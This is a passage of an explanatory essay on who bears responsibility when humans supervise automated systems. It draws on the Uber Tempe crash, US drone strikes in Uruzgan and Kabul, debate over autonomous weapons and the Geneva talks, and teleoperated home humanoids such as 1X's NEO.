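Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 s. Her last look down took about 5 s, during which the car travelled roughly 100 m. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

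The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan for its test cars. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos,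 and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Germany now requires a similar attention check for remote drivers.

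### The legal outcome

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, Smart Cities Dive reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum of one year in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions.

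The video evidence initially seemed to support Vasquez, who had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In the footage from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 s before impact. Four days after the crash, police recreated the scene at the same time of night with an officer holding a bicycle. The officer driving the Uber car could see her colleague from 194 m away. The footage was much darker than the scene would have looked to a person in the car, so the video alone made the crash seem much harder to avoid than it was.

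### Why people watch automation badly

Attention fades when people watch for something that rarely happens. People also come to trust a machine that usually works and check it less. The NTSB cites research showing that operators are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable machine can make its supervisor less attentive. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in a self-driving car.

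An experiment that the NTSB cites, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), measured this effect. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of these faults, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught about four fifths. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the faults. Unpredictable automation kept people alert, and a second task made constant automation harder to supervise. Uber added such a task when it switched to one operator with a tablet.

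Looking up doesn't immediately restore a driver's awareness. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that a driver who has been supervising has to work out again what is on the road and what the car is doing. Vasquez had about one second to do this.

Fading attention is a weaker explanation for watching a television show than for a wandering mind. Vasquez took her longest look down more than 23 minutes before the crash, so her distraction did not begin with tiredness at the end of the drive. The NTSB still regards such long distraction as a typical effect of trusting automation too much. Watching a show is compatible with that explanation, because dozens of uneventful trips could have made it seem safe.

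### Testing the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In EPIC's summary, blaming the nearest operator protects the technological system. Elish says this can happen without anyone planning it.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) developed the idea from several well-known accidents and the news coverage of them, including the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also applies the idea to the Tempe crash, quotes Elish's explanation of the Air France case: the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification covered, and no certification covered how pilots and automation worked together, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

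The Uber case is similar. The ADS reported no system fault, and it suppressed braking because Uber had designed it to. Only Vasquez visibly broke the rules. Investigators who looked only for departures from instructions would have found her phone use and missed the dangerous instructions in the software.

But it was fair to blame Vasquez for choosing to watch a show. She knew that Uber prohibited phones, she had trained for pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and she had working brakes. She also told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

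It was less fair to treat Vasquez's choice as the whole explanation. Uber had caught 18 other operators with phones despite checking only rarely, so it knew that inattention was a problem. It dismissed or retrained them, but the job still required one person to watch a mostly reliable car for hours. Uber alone decided to remove the second operator, delay the braking and give no early alert, and Vasquez could not have corrected those decisions by doing her job better.

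The operator's guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility, because each can be fully to blame for a different failure. The criminal outcome was lopsided, since the only person convicted had the least influence over the car's design. Uber still paid a settlement, faced public criticism from the NTSB and lost permission to test in Arizona.

### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people generally blame the human more. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In the cases most like the Tempe crash, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second driver failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100 and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

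| Study | Participants | Scenario | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Same, with new participants | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | The car hits five people when it could have hit one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

Participants rated the human higher in every study, but the difference was small in the national sample. They also rated the machine lower when a human was present. In the second study, a car that killed a pedestrian scored 75.6 when it was fully automated and 59.5 when a human supervisor had also failed to act. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine.

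Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when both drivers fail, and suggest federal safety rules instead. The 2.6-point gap is weak evidence for this worry. The 16-point drop is better evidence, but it comes from online volunteers reading invented cases, while real jurors would hear expert witnesses and argue with each other.

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people excuse a driver who is less able to respond. In their study, 250 people each read one of five stories in which a car suddenly alerted its driver to take over and then crashed. The driver was either attentive or had been distracted, briefly or for longer, by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not hold that driver less responsible. They also did not blame a daydreamer significantly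 less than someone who had chosen to read the news. In many of their explanations, they said the driver had agreed to supervise.

By contrast, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles* held the level of automation constant, which may explain why its results differ. People may blame a driver less when the car plainly leaves them little to do, but not when the driver has lost concentration.

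Researchers also disagree on whether people blame machines more than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts Awad and Levine's result with work by Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. *The Double Standard of Ownership* also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than humans for similar accidents. These findings can be partly compatible with Awad and Levine's, because comparing a human's crash with a machine's is different from dividing the blame for one crash between a human and a machine. However, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people blamed a human–robot team about as much as a team of two humans.

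Evidence about remote operators is scarce. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants judged a human drone pilot and artificial agents facing the same military dilemma. They blamed the pilot much more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. The experiment tested deliberate decisions, so it provides little evidence about how people blame a supervisor who misses a hazard.

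### Someone to blame and someone who can prevent the harm

A company can name a person as responsible without giving that person the time, information and means to prevent an accident. The same job title can cover both the responsibility and the ability to prevent accidents, so the two are easy to confuse. They are hard to separate even in research. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, assigned 300 adults to three scenarios about legal decisions made with AI. The human's authority, the human's chances to intervene and what the AI did all changed between scenarios, so the results cannot show which of these mattered.

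Vasquez had the means to prevent the crash, and if she had been watching, she would also have had the information and probably the time. The alert gave her only 0.2 s to react, so it was useless as a warning. The Waymo agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus had more time, but may have had a poor picture.

A remote supervisor with a reaction time of 1 s and a round-trip latency of 0.3 s would have needed 1.3 s to start braking Uber's car. If the car had sent an alert when it recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact, the supervisor's brake command would have arrived 0.1 s after the car hit Herzberg. A supervisor closely watching the car's dark video could have noticed her about 2 s before impact and started braking 0.7 s before it. But the car needed 2.1 s to stop, so even a perfectly attentive supervisor relying on that camera could not have prevented the collision, though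 the log would have shown that a trained person was in charge.

Before companies put anyone in such a job, they can test how many trained operators stop the car in time when a rare fault follows a long uneventful period. They can run this test in a simulator with the real cameras and delays. If most operators fail, the company needs to change the car or the job, because disciplining the next operator who misses a pedestrian will not make the car safer.

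## Drone strikes on civilians and the argument about autonomous weapons

An armed drone such as the Predator has a pilot and a camera operator in a ground station, often on another continent, while analysts elsewhere watch the same video. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many people prefer the drone because a human decides whom to attack and the video and radio traffic leave a record. Two US strikes on civilians in Afghanistan show how much accountability the human decision and the record provide.

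### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. A Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was watching three vehicles on a road about 7 miles away. The ground commander suspected that they carried fighters and ordered an airstrike, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that attack helicopters hit the convoy with missiles and rockets. The Predator did not fire. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, as Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* recounts.

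Analysts in Florida had reported seeing children in the drone's video. In parts of the crew's transcript published by the Los Angeles Times in 2011, a crew member doubted that children would be out at that hour. In later messages the children were called "adolescents", whom soldiers could more easily take for fighters. The ground commander relied on the crew's description, so he made the decision on worse information than the people watching the screen had. The helicopter crews were at the scene, but stopped firing only when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and suspected that women were present.

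The US Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also faulted two command posts that should have analysed the crew's information for the ground commander. After the strike, the posts waited 12 hours before reporting that civilians had probably died.

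The number of deaths is disputed. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times later reported a US count of 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23. The Afghan government at first announced 27 deaths.

Few strikes have left a better public record. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows the radio traffic almost minute by minute, including a gunship commander's warning at 5:31 a.m. that the aircraft was nearly out of fuel. Yet the penalties were administrative. General Stanley McChrystal, the US and NATO commander, reprimanded four senior officers. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that two junior officers received letters of admonishment. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to look further into the Predator crew's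 actions.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bombing killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at Kabul's airport, the US military was expecting another attack. A strike cell, the team that runs drone strikes, followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours because it had stopped at a place linked to Islamic State. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation. The team mistook his errands for preparations for an attack and his water containers for explosives. Its commander approved the strike, and a Reaper drone fired a missile as Ahmadi arrived home.

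No one disputes that the strike killed ten people. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, two other men and seven children, three of whom were two or three years old.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people in his review of the strike. He found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. One error was failing to notice a child just before the strike, according to Jurist's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Said told reporters that the child was visible in the video about two minutes before launch, but only to someone looking for one.

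The crews had hours to watch before both strikes, so latency, which has contributed to drone landing accidents, does not explain either one. In Kabul, watching longer may have made a mistake more likely, because each new stop on Ahmadi's route gave the team another event to misread. Said recommended adding a person to the strike cell to question its assumptions.

The military also kept much of the record to itself, so it could trace the strike long before anyone else could. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* describes how the public received a single page of findings in November 2021 while the full report stayed classified. In January 2023 the New York Times published 66 redacted pages from an earlier inquiry by US Central Command. According to Jurist's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), these pages showed that the military knew of civilian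 casualties by 2 a.m. on the morning after the strike, although it did not officially acknowledge them until mid-September. By then, reporters had identified Ahmadi and traced his movements.

### Why nobody lost their job over Kabul

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said publicly that he was fully responsible for the Kabul strike. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for it, including McKenzie.

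Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said called the strike "an honest mistake". He reasoned that the team sincerely believed it was stopping an imminent attack, had little time and broke no law, and that its errors did not amount to criminal negligence. He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from such an unusual one.

There is good reason not to punish honest mistakes. Analysts who expect to lose their careers over a wrong call may conceal errors that investigators need to know about, and soldiers who fear punishment may hesitate when an attack is real.

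Critics reply that sincerity is not enough when the evidence is weak. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account raises questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. If a team can watch an aid worker for eight hours and mistake him for a bomber, the people who designed the procedure bear some responsibility, even if everyone on the team followed it in good faith.

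*Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) uses the Uruzgan strike to question the assumption that civilian deaths are acceptable whenever an attack complies with the laws of war. Those laws forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and require precautions, but whether a commander complied depends on what he reasonably believed at the time. A commander who relies on a false report may therefore act lawfully, and the people who produced the report did not order the attack. The critics are right that an inquiry that looks only for individual crimes will miss this kind of failure. McHale's inquiry did better than Said's public findings because it named the units whose work had failed.

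### The argument for a responsibility gap

Autonomous weapons might make it harder to hold anyone responsible for civilian deaths. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it, and its maker and operator lose that control when the machine changes its behaviour through experience. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

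Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, but has reached this decision by its own processing. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody justly responsible for the deaths they cause.
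2. The programmer is not responsible, because an autonomous system can act in ways its programmer could not foresee. The programmer may even have warned the army of this.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon, not the commander, chose to attack these soldiers.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Since no one else is a plausible candidate, it is wrong to use the weapon.

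The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject at least one of them. Few dispute the fourth, at least for present machines, and most of the disagreement concerns the commander.

### Three replies

One reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. Suppose that in tests a weapon mistakes one civilian car in 200 for a military vehicle, and a commander releases 100 of these weapons where each will meet one civilian car. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The commander cannot predict which car the weapons will hit, but can foresee that one of them might hit a car. If nobody has measured the error rate, the commander is responsible for using a weapon without knowing how often it fails.

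Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that armies might hold commanders responsible for the risks they take, but thought this became less fair the more the weapon decides for itself. Prosecuting commanders is also difficult, because the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers think recklessness is not enough. Command responsibility does not help much, since it covers crimes by subordinates and a machine commits no crime. The reply therefore works as a moral argument in cases like the 39% example, but what the commander did may not fit any criminal offence. The state is still responsible for violations by its armed forces, whichever weapon they used.

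Others reply that armies and governments can close the responsibility gap by assigning duties in advance. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon can be divided among its developers and the chain of command. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016 that regulators should set a tolerable failure rate, as they do for bridges and other engineered products. Under their proposal, if a weapon fails more often than that because its maker was negligent, the maker is to blame. If it stays within the limit, a death may be nobody's fault, as when a bridge collapses in a storm that no reasonable standard would have covered.

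Assigning duties can work for compensation. Under German law on driverless cars, for example, the keeper's insurer pays without anyone having to prove fault. But an officer who had to sign for a thousand weapons without access to their test results would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

The third reply is that human organisations already have the same gap in responsibility. In Uruzgan, analysts saw children, a drone crew doubted the sighting, command posts added little and a ground commander gave the order. Each contributed to the deaths, but none both knew the facts and made the decision. Said found errors in the Kabul strike but no culprit. If it is wrong to use any means of war that leaves nobody justly responsible, Sparrow's argument seems to rule out much of modern warfare along with autonomous weapons.

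This is a strong objection to the claim that the gap is unique to machines, but it does not make the gap acceptable. After Uruzgan, McHale could question the people involved, and the military could retrain them. If an army replaces a crew with software, investigators have only the software's records in place of the crew's testimony.

The first premise is also open to doubt. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because a robot need not fire to protect itself. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as piloted drones, banning them to preserve accountability would lead to more civilian deaths. Sparrow does not weigh those deaths in his argument. However, no public evidence from combat establishes that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians, and an army that controls the records of its strikes is poorly placed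 to prove that they do.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often say that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but differ on what that requires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including people, machines and procedures, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there is a moral reason not to fire, such as a child in the car, the system should not fire.
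- **Tracing:** the system's action can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what the system could do and knew that they were responsible for its effects.

Having a person fire the weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for either tracking or tracing. In Uruzgan, once the analysts saw children, the US forces had a reason not to attack. The ground commander was never told this in a way that conveyed its importance, so the system failed to track that reason. The tracing condition was better satisfied, because the commander knew what the helicopters' missiles would do and that the order was his. But he did not know how unreliable his information was, so he only partly understood what the system could do.

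In Kabul, the members of the strike cell understood their weapons and procedures and would not knowingly have attacked an aid worker. They had full control of the missile, but the system still did not respond to the presence of the children.

Autonomous weapons can do better or worse than this, depending on where militaries use them. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may meet both conditions on the open sea, where almost nothing else approaches at such a speed and the captain who switches it on knows its limits. A flying munition that searches for radar signals can respond to a radar but not to a school next to it. Someone would have to rule out schools in the area before launch, and that check becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies. A learning weapon that searches a town for "fighters" would probably fail both conditions, because no current test could give its commander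 a sound understanding of how it will respond to every person it encounters.

The two conditions are better suited to designing a system than to judging one in court. They do not specify whose reasons count when a commander's orders conflict with the law, or how much understanding is enough, but they explain why adding a human supervisor to a weapon may achieve little, especially if the supervisor comes to trust it too much, as Vasquez trusted Uber's test car.

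### How jamming breaks the link

Remote control requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the drone's frequencies so that its receiver can no longer pick out the operator's commands. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is beside the target, 500 m from the drone, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strong as the operator's. The link therefore tends to fail in the last part of the attack, when the operator most needs to see the target. Flying low makes this worse, because hills and buildings block the operator's signal.

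Ukraine and Russia have responded to jamming by putting software on the drone. The operator usually picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone then tracks the target and steers itself to it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the higher rate, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Few commanders fighting for survival would give up this advantage to keep a person in control for the last few seconds.

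A drone at 20 m/s that loses its link 400 m from the target flies for another 20 s. In that time, a bus may pull up beside the military truck that the operator chose, and nobody can call the drone off. The drone's last pictures may never reach the ground, and it usually destroys itself in the attack, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the software steered it into the chosen truck or switched to the bus.

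The table compares three kinds of weapon when the link fails.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | When the link fails before an attack | Likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone such as the Reaper | Crew and commander | The crew cannot fire; the aircraft follows a preset route | Video and radio traffic on the ground |
| Attack drone with onboard final guidance | Operator, before the software takes over | The drone completes the attack | Video until the link fails |
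| Autonomous weapon | Software, within limits that people set | The attack goes ahead | Settings at launch and anything the weapon sent back |

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. That month Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, and the Ukrainian security service said software took over along a planned route when a drone lost its signal. Both statements can be true, so a drone with a pilot may still have been under software control when it struck.

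Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. By 2025 both armies were flying many drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot interrupt the cable, and the operator sees a clear picture until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it preserves human control and the video record. An army that says it needs onboard targeting because of jamming should have to explain why a cable would not work.

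Remote control may depend on a company that neither the pilot nor the commander controls, and that company, like an enemy, can cut the link. In early 2026 Ukraine complained that Russia was guiding drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government then restricted the service in Ukraine to approved terminals, which cut off many terminals that Russian forces were using.

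### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers armed aircraft that people fly remotely, but not munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it might not cover a drone that someone steers by cable all the way to the target.

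The directive does not ban autonomous weapons but, with some exceptions, requires senior officials to approve them before formal development begins. Its first version, from 2012, did not require a "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase never appeared in it. A weapon that attacks targets an operator has selected counts as only semi-autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of homing munitions that lock on after launch. A jammed drone finishing an attack on a truck its operator had chosen would probably belong in this category. If it switched to the bus, that would be what the 2012 directive calls an unintended engagement. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this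 directive lists jamming among the causes of such failures.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It also seeks to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that the military depends on. Its passage on accountability holds commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy but does not mention wrongful killings.

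The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Until a new text is public, the 2023 directive is the best guide to the policy, but it may not describe practice. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. In October, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

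The definitions may also be too narrow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that policy should treat the whole chain of software, from target detection to attack, as a weapon system. Suppose one program finds vehicles, another ranks them and a third proposes a drone for each, and an operator then approves 50 attacks in ten minutes. The operator has formally selected every target but has had an average of 12 seconds to consider each one, whereas the Kabul team had eight hours to assess one car and still got it wrong.

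A Senate committee's June draft of the annual defence bill proposes more specific rules. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, as well as records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The records would help investigators most, provided the weapon transmits them before it explodes. The requirement to be able to stop the weapon is harder to meet, because armies want onboard targeting for when no signal gets through. A time limit or fixed area that the weapon enforces by itself would not save the people on the bus, but it would still work under jamming.

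### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva, more than 100 states pushed for new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Russian objections defeated the proposal after an all-night session on 20–21 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States as reluctant too.

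The conference instead told a group of experts to draft rules by consensus. They have until 2028, and whether the rules should be legally binding depends on their recommendation, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) regards the result as the least that the parties could agree on. The result still goes beyond another round of discussion, since the experts have to produce a text.

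Any party can block that text in 2028, as Russia did this time. States that want a treaty could then negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would bind many states, but not the two whose objections kept binding rules out of the Geneva decision.

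## Household humanoids operated from elsewhere

Control of a home robot can pass from software to a remote operator in the middle of a chore, and the customers, children and visitors around it may not notice the change. The reverse happens when a drone is jammed during an attack and software takes over from its pilot.

The best-known example is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that is 5 ft 6 in tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). Its maker, 1X, was founded in Norway and is now based in California. The company began taking orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 per robot or $499 a month for a subscription that starts later.

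### NEO's expert mode

If NEO can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session with a person whom 1X calls an Expert. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the Expert guides or supervises the robot, which sounds like supervisory control. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes people in virtual-reality headsets who teleoperate it, which is closer to direct remote control. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) explains that even in teleoperation, software first translates the operator's movements to suit the robot's body, and a controller on the robot then commands each joint. The operator decides where the hand goes, but usually leaves the robot's balance to software.

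According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the operators are 1X employees at the company's California headquarters, who see and hear through the robot. Headsets may limit how long they can work without a break. In tests for *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, people reported discomfort after an average of 19 minutes with a headset, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen. The tests included at most nine sessions per device, but the difference is large. Many household chores take longer than 19 minutes.

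Owners choose the time and the chores in an app, as Fortune (2025) reported, and have to approve each session. They can also declare rooms off limits and have people blurred in the operator's picture, according to The Jerusalem Post. Lights in the robot's "ear rings" signal a remote session, though a visitor would have to know what they mean. An operator who sees a child blurred may not notice that she is reaching for something.

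The owner can also control NEO remotely with a phone or headset. A movement by the robot may therefore come from its software, a 1X employee or the owner.

### How much NEO does by itself

1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from its first day in a home. When The Wall Street Journal tested the robot that month, every task needed a remote operator, according to DroneXL (2025). The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, admitted that people would do most of the work at first. The test does not refute the promise, which concerned robots that 1X would deliver later, but it shows how much 1X still had to do.

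1X has since announced software called the World Model, which it claimed was allowing NEO to start learning on its own. In July 2026 it showed new hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes. However, 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites Wired's finding that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concluded that NEO was still not reliably autonomous enough for everyday chores. The most useful figure would be the number of operator minutes per hour of housework, but outsiders can't work that out from videos.

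Paying customers could eventually provide better evidence. 1X received 10,000 pre-orders in five days. In April, it told these customers that some would get their robots in 2026 and others later, and that most of the first robots off the line were going to employees for testing at home (*NEO Factory*, 2026). On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still described NEO as upcoming and reported Børnich's promise of deliveries before the end of the year.

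1X has a strong financial reason to reduce remote operation. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a day, 1X would need 70,000 operator hours a week, or 1,750 people working 40 hours each. Each subscriber would use about 30 hours a month, so the $499 monthly fee would bring in about $16.60 per operator hour. That is slightly less than California's minimum wage, and the fee also has to cover the robot. An owner who buys NEO for the work its operators do can't assume that 1X will keep offering as much operator time.

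### Tesla's demonstration and undisclosed operators

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a film studio near Los Angeles. Software controlled their walking, but people off stage helped to run them. Elon Musk's presentation did not mention this. One guest asked a robot and learned that a human was assisting it, but those who didn't ask could easily have believed they were talking to a machine.

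At another Tesla event, in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus raised both hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell over backwards. Many viewers concluded that it was copying an operator who had just stopped work. If they were right, an operator in another room caused a fall that could have hurt anyone standing behind the robot.

Customers cannot yet buy Tesla's Optimus. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that production has started. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI. Other companies' videos can also leave it unclear whether an operator is steering the robot. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes one such video, in which a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree lifts a car off a trapped person.

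Hiding the operator misleads buyers about what they are paying for. Someone who watches a robot fold a shirt may expect it to do so at any hour, without an appointment or a stranger looking around the bedroom. Darvish and colleagues note that people expect a great deal of humanoids because the robots look human, which makes this mistake more likely.

For bystanders, the danger is misplaced trust. Suppose a robot stops short of a toddler because its operator saw him. His grandmother thinks the software stopped it, so she leaves him alone with the robot the next day, when no operator is connected. The stop was good evidence that the robot was safe around him under that operator, but it didn't show how the software would behave alone. A clumsy new operator could also cause the opposite mistake by making her distrust software that works well.

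1X has been more open than Tesla was in 2024, since it told buyers about its operators before they ordered. The Robot Report suggests that 1X go further and sell NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely, provided it makes clear when a person is in control. This would be more honest than presenting the operators as a temporary aid to an autonomous robot, though 1X would have to charge more for the operators' time. Tesla and Unitree could label each video clip with the kind of control used, at almost no cost.

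### How remote work becomes training data

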